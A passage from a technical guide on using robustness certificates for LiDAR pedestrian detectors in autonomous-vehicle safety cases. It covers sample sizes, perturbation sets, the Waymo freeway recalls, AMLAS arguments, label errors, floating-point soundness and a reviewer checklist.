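Real recordings contain their own vibration and sensor error, so they are not nominal frames either. If a distance reading can be wrong by 2 cm in the recording and by 2 cm in the opposite direction on the road, the two readings can differ by 4 cm. The perturbation set has to cover all 4 cm unless the engineers can remove the error from the recordings.

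### How many encounters

The frames of one approach are too alike to count as separate evidence, so the statistics have to count encounters.

Call an encounter bad if it has at least m uncertified frames. If the true share of bad encounters is p, the chance of finding none in N independent encounters is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/N. To show that fewer than one encounter in 10,000 is bad, a team needs about 30,000 encounters with no bad ones, and more if it finds any:

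| Bad encounters found | Encounters needed to show a rate below one in 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 |

A team should plan for finding some bad encounters, because even if the true rate is one in 20,000, half the maximum allowed, the chance of finding none in 30,000 encounters is only 22%.

The published evidence is much smaller. Huang and colleagues certified one detector in all 62 of their rotation scenarios. If these were 62 independent encounters, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share that could not be certified would be about 5%. But the scenarios reuse 15 locations, and if only the locations are independent, the limit rises to about 18%. Neither figure applies to real driving, because the researchers chose the scenarios in a simulator rather than sampling them from the road.

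Collecting 30,000 encounters is feasible with some types of road user. It takes 375 hours of driving if the car meets 80 stopped cars an hour, but 30,000 hours if it has to brake for a pedestrian only once an hour. Repeated trips along one street add less evidence than these totals suggest, because the same parked cars and people keep reappearing.

The bound does not reduce the driving needed to demonstrate a crash target. The earlier target of one crash in a million hours allowed the dangerous pattern in at most one in 80 million encounters. Demonstrating that rate would take 240 million encounters, or three million hours at 80 encounters an hour. A team with no certificates could demonstrate the same target by driving three million hours without a crash.

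After retraining the detector, the team can recompute every certificate from its existing recordings without driving again. However, if engineers keep adjusting the detector until it does well on the recorded encounters, those encounters are no longer a fair sample, so the team has to keep some in reserve.

### Keeping the certificates true

Thirty thousand encounters of 55 frames each contain 1.65 million frames. If each frame's smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, up to 1,650 certificates would be false on average, and the method does not prevent several of them from occurring in the same encounter.

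To be 99% confident that none of the certificates is false, the team can lower the permitted error to about 6 × 10⁻⁹ per frame. With 1,000 noisy copies, this only reduces the largest change that smoothing can certify from about 2.5 to about 2.1 times the noise level.

At 50 ms a run, processing 1,000 noisy copies of each frame would take one processor about 2.6 years, or 1,000 processors about a day. This assumes a simple set that needs one round of copies per frame. If each frame needs 600 cells, as it does for COMMIT's full rotation range, 1,000 processors would need about a year and a half.

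### Deviations outside the set

The probability that some deviation leaves the set may be the largest part of the bound. Engineers can estimate this probability directly for a cause they can measure. For example, an instrument on the LiDAR mount could record displacement during every trip, which would require no labelling or detector runs. If the displacement stays inside the set in 60,000 independent encounters, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of it leaving the set is one in 20,000 per encounter.

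Fog, occlusion and unfamiliar objects are harder. If a van hides the road user, the LiDAR points differ from those in a clear view by more than small movements. One of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 followed a collision of this general kind. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car had been following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. A certificate for the frames in which the officer was visible would not cover how the car should behave in the frames that followed.

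Counting every such encounter as a crash would be too pessimistic, because a car often copes with deviations outside the set. A tighter bound is

*P(at least m misses) ≤ P(U ≥ m) + P(outside) × P(at least m misses | outside)*

where "outside" means that some deviation in the encounter leaves the set. Suppose that 0.5% of encounters involve light fog or partial occlusion beyond the set, and that ordinary tests of 150 such encounters find none with 14 or more misses. The upper limit for those encounters is 2%, so they add at most one dangerous encounter in 10,000 overall.

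Brief excursions outside the set need not count in full either. If a pothole pushes four frames outside, those frames can add at most four misses. The team could therefore count encounters with at least ten uncertified frames, plus those with at least five frames outside the set. Any encounter with 14 misses must belong to at least one of these groups.

Putting the invented figures together shows how far this kind of evidence reaches:

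| Source of risk | Evidence | Upper limit per encounter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 14 uncertified frames | 30,000 encounters, none bad | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mount displaced beyond the set | 60,000 measured encounters, none outside | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Light fog or partial occlusion | 0.5% of encounters, with a limit of 2% on those that are dangerous | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

At 80 encounters an hour, the total is at most one dangerous pattern every 50 hours. Not every pattern ends in a crash, but Oboril and colleagues suggest a target of at least a million hours, which is 20,000 times longer. The total also leaves out anything the team failed to list, which is the problem of unknown conditions in ISO 21448. To close the gap, the safety case needs evidence about what happens after the detector fails, such as how often a separate obstacle check stops the car in those encounters.

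### Sets with no physical cause

If a perturbation set is too small or too unlike real disturbances, almost every real deviation lies outside it. The probability of leaving the set is then close to 1, and the bound is useless even if every frame is certified. For example, ordinary range error changes a whole LiDAR sweep by several metres in Euclidean distance, which puts it well outside a ball with a radius of 10 cm.

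Engineers can define the set of perturbations that a certificate covers by their physical cause. Suppose that hitting a kerb can tilt the LiDAR by up to 0.2°. At 34 m, a 0.2° tilt moves the points on a pedestrian by about 12 cm, all in nearly the same direction. A set defined by the tilt angle contains exactly the shifts that such tilts can produce, and a workshop can measure the angle on cars in service.

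The set also has to allow for causes that act together. If one certificate covers tilt and another covers range error, a frame with both is in neither set. A set that includes the combinations is larger, so the detector will pass certification on fewer frames.

### Easy frames and missing encounters

A high certified recall may come mostly from frames in which the road user is close and easy to detect. Counting the uncertified frames in each encounter partly solves this problem. Suppose that as the vehicle approaches a road user, it records 14 uncertified frames at long range and 41 certified ones close up, followed by another 100 easy frames. The extra frames raise certified recall from 75% to 91%, but the encounter still rates poorly because the number of uncertified frames remains 14.

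The pattern still has to apply to the right distances. In the 50 km/h pedestrian example, three uncertified frames between 34 and 27 m make the window bad, no matter how many frames the team certifies at 10 m.

Teams can also lose hard encounters before they start counting. Annotators may be unable to label a person who returns three LiDAR points, and software that extracts encounters from a recording may skip those in which the detector never found anyone. The safest rule is to count every frame with an unlabelled road user as uncertified. Finding these road users requires another source, such as a camera, a second vehicle or a staged test.

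The recordings must also match the way the automated car drives. Recording with the automated system in control and a safety driver on board removes much of the mismatch.

Random sampling can still miss rare road users. If one encounter in 10,000 involves an overturned lorry, a sample of 30,000 has a 5% chance of containing none. Even a sample containing three would provide very little information about overturned lorries in general.

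### Weighting robustness by how often inputs occur

In software engineering, a program's operational profile is a statistical description of how it will be used. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) combine this profile with evidence about robustness, and they describe their model as the first to do so for deep-learning classifiers. The model draws on partition-based testing, which divides the possible inputs into groups, and gives a reliability figure similar to the traditional probability of failure per demand.

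In simplified form, the calculation is

*P(wrong answer) = sum over groups of P(input falls in the group) × P(wrong answer | group).*

The following invented figures for pedestrian frames show what the weighting does:

| Group | Share of inputs | Wrong answers within the group | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking adults, daylight | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Walking adults, dusk | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
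| Wheelchair users | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.38% |

An unweighted average of the three error rates would be about 7%, a large overestimate for the road as a whole. The total error rate of 0.38% is a better estimate of overall reliability, but it doesn't show that the detector fails on one wheelchair user in five. A safety case would need to report both the total and the error rate for wheelchair users.

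In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea to searching for failures. They argue that ordinary searches for adversarial examples ignore how the software will be used, and so may waste effort on inputs that are unrealistic or very rare. They propose looking for "operational" adversarial examples, which are relatively likely to appear in use. The paper contains an initial design and a research plan, so it does not establish how much the method would improve reliability.

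Their criticism also applies to certificates. A certificate gives every change in the set equal weight, so one change that no real sensor could produce is enough to leave a frame uncertified. Weighting the changes by probability would remove this pessimism but bring back the problem of the slipped bracket. If only 5% of displacements cause a miss, the team again has to know whether those displacements come and go or last for the whole approach.

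A sensible compromise is to use the worst case within each frame and the operational profile across encounters. Each group's contribution is its share of encounters multiplied by the upper limit on the rate of bad encounters in that group. The team can also use these contributions to decide where to collect more data. To show that a group making up 1% of encounters adds at most one bad encounter in 20,000, the team needs a limit of 0.5% within the group, which takes about 600 encounters with no bad ones.

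The method is difficult to apply directly to LiDAR. A sweep can have 300,000 coordinates, and splitting each one in two would create 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ groups of inputs. Engineers therefore have to group inputs by a few descriptions, such as distance, lighting and type of road user, and the model can behave very differently on inputs within the same broad group. The reliability figure also covers only single inputs to a classifier, so a team would have to adapt it to detection and to whole encounters. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) addresses the related task of building safety arguments on such assessments.

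### Waymo's freeway pause

Even perfect detection does not ensure safe driving. In November 2026, Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways after its cars had repeatedly entered closed lanes. The published facts do not establish what went wrong, so the case is not clear evidence that planners fail when perception is right.

In its July filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed six similar events in Phoenix in April, in which cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed the defect to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first cause would lie in the planner and the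 second in perception, but Waymo did not specify in the filing which applied to each Bay Area event.

Waymo updated the software to improve recognition and priorities, and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, then three on 9 November. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted the company's freeway driving on 11 November, noting that the incursions had continued despite the earlier corrective steps. The order applied only to California, but Waymo voluntarily paused freeway driving in its other markets too.

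For the autumn incidents, Claims Journal reports only Waymo's description of "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving, so attributing them to perception or planning would be a guess. Waymo was still working on a remedy and reported no collisions or injuries.

Two other Waymo recalls are clearer examples of failure after a correct detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a car on faster roads may slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), also from NHTSA, describes one in which cars stopping for a school bus could set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In the flood case, a certificate for the detection would have been true, but the car would still have entered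 the water.

Certifying the detection of individual cones would not have covered the freeway hazard either, because a 3D box around each cone is only part of the input a car needs. The car also has to infer from cones, signs and vehicles together that a lane is closed, then give that conclusion enough weight against other dangers.

### What fleet evidence adds

Fleet data include failures of the planner, the brakes and everything else that a detector certificate doesn't cover. Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its robotaxis are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

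No per-frame certificate could support a claim of that kind. The comparison doesn't require a list of hazardous patterns, a perturbation set or an assumption about which component failed. It also counts crashes directly, and crashes are the subject of the safety case's top claim.

Fleet-wide mileage is weaker evidence for particular hazards. If a type of event never occurred in 300 million driverless miles, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be about one in 100 million miles, but only for the same mix of roads and software. Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). We can therefore learn little about closed freeway lanes from a fleet-wide average, just as we can learn little about pedestrians at 34 m from average recall.

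Crash counts can also miss a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone. The autumn closed-lane incidents added no collisions to Waymo's record, but the DMV judged the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because there were people and equipment in the construction zones. Reports of near misses and traffic violations were more informative here than the crash rate.

| Evidence | Before driverless launch | After launch |
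| --- | --- | --- |
| Certified encounters | An upper limit on dangerous misses caused by bounded deviations | A new limit for a retrained detector, from the same recordings |
| Measured deviations | How often test cars leave the perturbation set | Whether ageing cars leave it more often |
| Incident reports | Problems that occur with a safety driver on board | Hazards that nobody listed, including those without a crash |
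| Crash comparison | Very little about driverless operation | How the whole vehicle compares with human drivers in the conditions it has met |

Certificates are available before the public is exposed to the risk, whereas fleet evidence can be collected only afterward. Each software release also weakens the existing fleet evidence, because miles driven with the old version support the new one only if the changes did not make it worse. Recomputing the certificates can help show that the detector has not become worse, but it cannot do this for a revised planner.

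### When a certificate carries weight

One way to judge a certificate's importance is to remove it from the safety case and see how much the calculated risk rises. By this test, the certificates matter in the slipped-bracket example, where one car in 1,000 has the fault. Without evidence that the detector tolerates the fault, the team must assume that every encounter in those cars is dangerous, which adds 10 × 10⁻⁴ to the risk per encounter. With certificates on 30,000 encounters and none of them bad, a risk limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ covers all displacements within the set.

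Per-frame certificates would give a system-level claim almost no support if LiDAR brackets slipped in only one car in ten million, or if the team could inspect every bracket before each trip. Other evidence may also be cheaper. Engineers could mount the LiDAR 0.95 cm too high and drive the car, although that would test only one displacement, while the certificate covers all of them.

To support a system-level claim with per-frame certificates, the team needs a measured physical cause, a perturbation set that contains its effects, and enough independent encounters to show that missed detections stay within their allotted share of the risk. The car has to run the certified detector. Closed-loop tests have to support the number of misses assumed to be dangerous, and the risk from deviations outside the set must be small enough that the certified part of the risk still matters to the total.

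If any of these is missing, the certificate is only supporting evidence. It can help a team compare two detectors, find distances at which detection is fragile, or choose encounters for track tests. COMMIT's results are currently supporting evidence because they come from a simulator and include no estimate of how often real deviations would fall outside the set.

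## Writing the certificate into the argument and reviewing it

Manufacturers have at least one published example of a robustness result used in a safety argument. In January 2025 BSI, the British standards body, issued a report that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a camera detector for stop signs. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows the detector from vehicle requirement to test evidence. The example only illustrates the process, but manufacturers could easily repeat its weak steps in a real safety case.

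### From missed stop signs to a haze plot

The derivation starts with the number of missed stop signs that the safety analysis allows per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs the car should meet gives the permitted chance of missing any one sign. The car sees each sign in many frames, so engineers then work out how many detections it needs and how far away it needs them. Hawkins gives no figures for these steps, only the requirements that result:

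- The detector correctly detects stop signs on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 m.
- It rarely reports a stop sign where none exists.
- It places each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example and sets the false-detection limit at 1% per frame. At ten frames a second, that limit could allow 360 false stop signs an hour.

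Hawkins then replaces all three requirements with a single requirement that the model achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A further requirement extends this to listed conditions, including four levels of rain and fog, glare, darkness, and signs that are damaged or up to 50% hidden. The evidence for fog is a plot, made with the DeepCert method, in which the score stays at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5.

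### What mean average precision loses

Mean average precision is average precision averaged over all object classes, so for stop signs alone the two are the same.

Suppose a detector never reports a false stop sign but cannot find 10% of the real ones at any threshold. Its precision is 1 for the first 90% of the recall scale and counts as zero for the rest, so its average precision is 0.90. It meets the model requirement, but its recall can never reach the 95% that the vehicle needs. Its average precision would also be the same if all its misses lay between 60 and 80 m.

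The position requirement has a similar problem. Hawkins proposes to show that a box with too little overlap (IoU) also breaks the 1.2 m limit. That would show only that the overlap test is not too strict. For safety, the team has to show the reverse, that every box with a position error above 1.2 m fails the overlap test, which may well be false. If the car estimates distance from a sign's apparent size, a box 10% too small in width and height still has an IoU of 0.81 but places a sign at 80 m about 9 m too far away.

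*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) argues that anyone who uses IoU in a safety argument has to explain how it relates to safety. The simplest remedy is to test the vehicle requirement directly by measuring recall in each distance band at the car's own threshold. Mean average precision can still help a team choose between candidate models.

### What the haze result proves

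Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, designed their method for image classifiers. They model haze by blending every pixel x with a fixed colour C:

*x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC*

At a haze level ε of 0.5, the image is half original and half flat colour.

The traffic-sign study used images of 32 × 32 pixels in seven classes, all of them speed limits. The classifier labels a picture of one sign and never has to find a sign in a street scene, so a proof about its label does not cover missed signs. Hawkins calls the chosen detector "Model 3b", which is also the name of a classifier in the DeepCert study. In their 2025 account, Paterson and colleagues describe the haze plot as illustrative and say that verifying the boxes would require a different formal method.

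DeepCert can test a network or prove a result about it, and the two methods can give different results. The DeepCert study ran proofs only on small networks, with 30 images for each pair of networks. It tested the more accurate models, including 3B, without running proofs on them. For one image from another dataset, testing put the lowest harmful haze level at 0.365, but the proof tool found an error at 0.0723. The network was correct again by 0.18 and failed again at 0.365. The tests missed the lower error because they searched by halving the interval. A search that finds an error at 0.5 tries 0.25 next, gets a correct answer, and never tries a lower level.

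Even a proof up to a haze level of 0.5 would need a link to real fog, where haze increases with distance. In a simple standard model, the haze level at distance d is 1 − 0.05^(d/V), where V is the visibility. With a visibility of 100 m, haze reaches 0.5 at about 23 m and 0.91 at 80 m. In that fog, the proof would cover only signs within about 23 m, although the requirement extends to 80 m.

### AMLAS as the order of work

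Both accounts of the stop-sign example follow AMLAS, the University of York method that Borg and colleagues used for SMIRK. AMLAS has six stages, each ending with a partly blank GSN diagram for the team to fill in.

1. **Scope.** Describe the component, the vehicle and the environment, and list the safety requirements that the component has to meet.
2. **Requirements.** Turn these into measurable requirements on performance and robustness, and check that nothing got lost.
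3. **Data.** Collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. Check that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced (verification data can deliberately contain more hard cases).
4. **Learning.** Train candidate models, choose one and record the reasons.
5. **Verification.** Have people outside the development team test the model on data it has never met, and add formal proofs where possible.
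6. **Deployment.** Check the assumptions about hardware, software and sensors, repeat the tests on the real platform and plan the monitoring.

A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

The certificate is evidence for stage 5, but the team should commit to the certificate's perturbation set in stage 2. Otherwise the team could later shrink the set until enough frames pass.

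For a formal proof, the stage 5 diagram requires the team to present the result and to argue that the mathematical model represents the real network and its environment, and that the proved property captures the intent of the safety requirement. The haze result would not support either argument, because it concerns a classifier's label under uniform haze, while the requirement concerns a detector in fog.

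### A fragment for a pedestrian detector

The fragment below uses example numbers for a LiDAR detector in a car travelling at up to 50 km/h. As worked out earlier, the tracker has to confirm a pedestrian by 27 m, and its last five-frame window starts at 34 m. The equivalent band for 30 km/h is 14 to 18 m. In the perturbation set, every point can move by up to 6 cm along its beam, which allows for 3 cm of error in the recording and 3 cm on the road.

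The top claim allows one failure in 1,000 encounters. Half of this allowance covers windows with too many uncertified frames, and the other half covers changes outside the perturbation set. Demonstrating each half with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 independent encounters without a failure, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

| Node | Evidence | Likeliest defeater | How a reviewer would spot it |
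| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top claim: the tracker fails to confirm a visible pedestrian in time in at most one encounter in 1,000 | The subclaims below, and 6,000 encounters in which no final window has three or more uncertified frames | The encounters are repeated passes of the same few people | Count the distinct people, places and days |
| Context: dry city streets in daylight, people over 1 m tall with at least half the body in view | The ODD definition and the software that enforces it | The cars also drive at dusk or in drizzle | Compare the definition with trip and weather logs |
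| Assumption: any three detections in five frames confirm a pedestrian | Tracker specification and tests | A later release requires three in a row | Read the setting in the released software |
| Assumption: the car stops if the tracker confirms the pedestrian in time | Track tests and closed-loop tests | Braking is weaker or later than the formula assumes | Recalculate the distance from the worst measured braking and delay |
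| Subclaim 1: certified recall is at least 95% from 27 to 34 m, and separately from 14 to 18 m | For each labelled pedestrian, a proved minimum score and maximum position error | Engineers certified at a lower threshold than the car uses | Compare the two configuration files |
| Subclaim 2: changes to the sweep stay inside the perturbation set in all but one encounter in 2,000 | Range-error measurements on clothing of several colours and materials, and checks for other changes in 6,000 encounters | The limit comes from a data sheet and a bright, flat target | Ask for the largest error by material, distance and sensor age |
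| Subclaim 3: the test data represent the pedestrians in the ODD, with correct labels | Sampling plan and an independent check of the labels | Annotators overlooked people | Have someone relabel a random sample with the help of camera footage |
| Subclaim 4: the car runs the certified detector | A hash (a short code computed from the network file) and repeat tests on the car's computer | Engineers compressed the network after certifying it | Compare the hash from a production car with the one in the certification report |

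The team has to investigate every defeater in the table. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until the team has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain in *Defeater Cards* that some published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They propose a one-page card for each defeater that records the claim at risk, the source of the doubt, its severity, what would trigger it, who assessed it, and what risk remains after any fix. For subclaim 2, the trigger might be a new supplier of LiDAR windows. They also warn that a team can fill its cards with trivial doubts and leave out the serious ones, so a long list of closed defeaters is not reassuring in itself.

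### People missing from the labels

Unlabelled pedestrians seriously threaten subclaim 3 because they don't lower the certified recall. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) checked 1,497 training images from KITTI, in which the original annotators had marked 896 pedestrians. The check found 228 more with no box and 156 with inaccurate boxes, although these counts depend on how certain the checkers had to be and how small a person could be and still count.

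Suppose a detector finds 95% of the 896 labelled pedestrians and none of the 228 unlabelled ones. Its reported recall is 95%, but its true recall is about 76%. This is the worst case, but people whom annotators overlook are probably harder for the detector to find too.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found a similar pattern across KITTI's object classes. The training images had 17,371 missing boxes and 5,533 misplaced ones. These counts include objects in areas that KITTI deliberately excludes from scoring. A reviewer who checks only whether the existing boxes fit would overlook the missing boxes, which are the more common error.

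Labels can also define objects differently than the claim does. *ParisLuco3D* (2023) notes that boxes in Waymo's dataset exclude large objects that pedestrians carry. A certificate based on those boxes would not show that the car leaves room for a ladder on someone's shoulder.

### Certificates that assume exact arithmetic

Subclaim 4 can fail even if the network file is unchanged. Most certificates describe a network that uses exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once.

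Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with four types of hidden behaviour, and every verifier they tried missed at least two of them. One network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly on a graphics processor in batches of ten, but only 0.11% one at a time. A laboratory that tests in batches could miss such a fault in a car that processes one sweep at a time.

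Those networks were sabotaged, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also looked for false certificates in three ordinary image classifiers. With 32-bit numbers, false certificates existed only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. With 16-bit numbers, they existed for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. A search of the test images found none for the 32-bit networks at the usual sizes of change.

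Murray then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors. Accuracy hardly fell, but at least 24 of 9,549 certificates for one network were false, as were 7.9% of those for another. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish these networks from unaltered ones. Murray's own certifier includes a margin for rounding error that is proved to be sufficient, but so far it works only for simple classifiers. Randomized smoothing is also vulnerable to rounding errors. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a classifier that receives false certificates and proposes a corrected method.

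Rounding is probably a minor doubt for a 32-bit network that the manufacturer trained itself. It deserves more attention if the car uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, or if the weights come from a supplier the manufacturer cannot audit. In either case, the certification report should state the number format, processor, software library and batch size, and the team should repeat a sample of the tests on the car's own computer.

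### Recertifying after a change

Some software changes void every certificate, and others only require a recount:

| Change | Effect on the certificates | What the team has to redo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher confidence threshold | Certificates with a proved minimum score below the new threshold no longer count | Recount certified recall and bad encounters |
| Lower confidence threshold | All still hold | False-positive tests |
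| New tracker rule | All still hold | Recount bad encounters and repeat the closed-loop tests |
| Retrained network | All void | Recompute every certificate |
| Compressed network or new computer | Void unless the proof covers the difference | Recompute or adjust, then test on the car's computer |
| New LiDAR model | True only of the old recordings | Measure the new sensor's errors, then record, label and certify new frames |

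The team should store the proved minimum score for each pedestrian instead of a pass or fail, so that it can recount the results if the threshold changes. If the minimum is 0.55, the certificate holds at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6.

A change to the tracker can invalidate the safety argument without affecting any certificate. Suppose the detector has certificates for the first, second, fourth and fifth frames of a window. The window passes if the tracker needs any three detections, but fails if the tracker needs three in a row.

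Retraining takes more work than any other change, and its effect is hard to predict. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024), a retrained digit classifier kept its proved robustness on all 25 samples, but a retrained aircraft collision-avoidance network lost a safety property and needed repair.

In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) recertify compressed networks up to 4.1 times faster than by starting again. They estimate an upper limit ζ on the share of noisy copies for which the old and new networks disagree. They then subtract ζ from p, the proved share of votes for the winning answer, and recalculate the certified radius as σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ). For 8-bit versions of two image classifiers, ζ averaged less than 0.01. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.90, subtracting 0.009 reduces the radius from 0.32 to 0.31. The same subtraction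 should work for the share of noisy copies on which a detector's score clears the threshold. After retraining, however, ζ may be too large to leave a useful radius.

Engineers can also reuse parts of earlier formal proofs, but *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit varies widely between networks and in some cases is unlikely to exist. A release schedule should therefore allow time to recompute everything.

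### What to monitor and when to reopen the case

AMLAS calls for two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component while the car drives, so the car can switch to a safer mode. Offline monitoring looks for changes that make the requirements out of date. For example, if electric scooters become common after launch, every pedestrian certificate stays true, but the claim no longer covers everyone the car has to avoid.

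Late confirmations test the top claim directly. Once a car has detected a pedestrian at 15 m, engineers can replay the log backwards to find where that person was at 34 m and whether the tracker confirmed them by 27 m. If the true rate is one late confirmation in 1,000 encounters, 10,000 encounters will contain ten on average, and the chance of 16 or more is below 5%. That many should therefore reopen the safety case. A single late confirmation that leads to a collision or emergency braking should reopen it immediately.

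People whom the car never detects leave nothing to replay, so the team still needs a second sensor or hand-labelled samples to find them.

Measuring **range error** tests subclaim 2. Each car can scan a dark cloth at a known distance whenever it returns to its depot. An error above 3 cm should take that car out of service, and the same error in several cars should reopen the safety case. A steady rise towards 3 cm is a reason to act earlier.

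The team can test subclaim 4 with the network hash. Every car can compute the hash at start-up and disable autonomous driving if it does not match the certified network's hash. The team should also check the confidence threshold and tracker settings, because these can change without changing the hash.

Conditions outside the context matter even if nothing goes wrong. If the context excludes dusk but logs show that cars regularly drive then, the team has no certified evidence for those trips and has to restrict the cars or extend the argument.

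If the team reopens the safety case, it should restrict how the cars drive until it finds the cause. It can lower their speed limit, which leaves more time to confirm a pedestrian, or suspend driving in the affected conditions. Under UL 4600, the shares of late confirmations, range errors and mismatches would be safety performance indicators, so the safety case should set their thresholds before launch.

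### A reviewer's checklist

| Question | Example of a failing answer |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Which claim would lose its support if you removed the certificate? | "It shows that our perception is robust." |
| 2. What property of the output did you prove? | "The object keeps the same label." |
| 3. What is the certified recall in the distance band where the car has to react? | "It is 96% over the whole test set." |
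| 4. How do you know that the perturbation set contains the real errors? | "We used the value from the benchmark." |
| 5. Which pedestrians did you leave out? | "Only those with fewer than five LiDAR points." |
| 6. How many independent encounters did you certify, and how many were bad? | "We certified 1.2 million frames." |
| 7. Did you measure certified recall and false positives at the car's threshold? | "We certified at 0.3 and counted false positives at 0.6." |
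| 8. Does the car run exactly the detector that you certified? | "Yes, apart from the smoothing and the conversion to 8-bit numbers." |
| 9. How does the proof allow for rounding on the car's computer? | "The verifier is mathematically sound." |
| 10. How likely is it that any of the certificates is false? | "Each one is 99.9% certain, and we have a million of them." |
| 11. What do you redo after retraining the network? | "We check that mean average precision has not fallen." |
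| 12. What result on the road would make you withdraw the claim? | "A fatal crash." |
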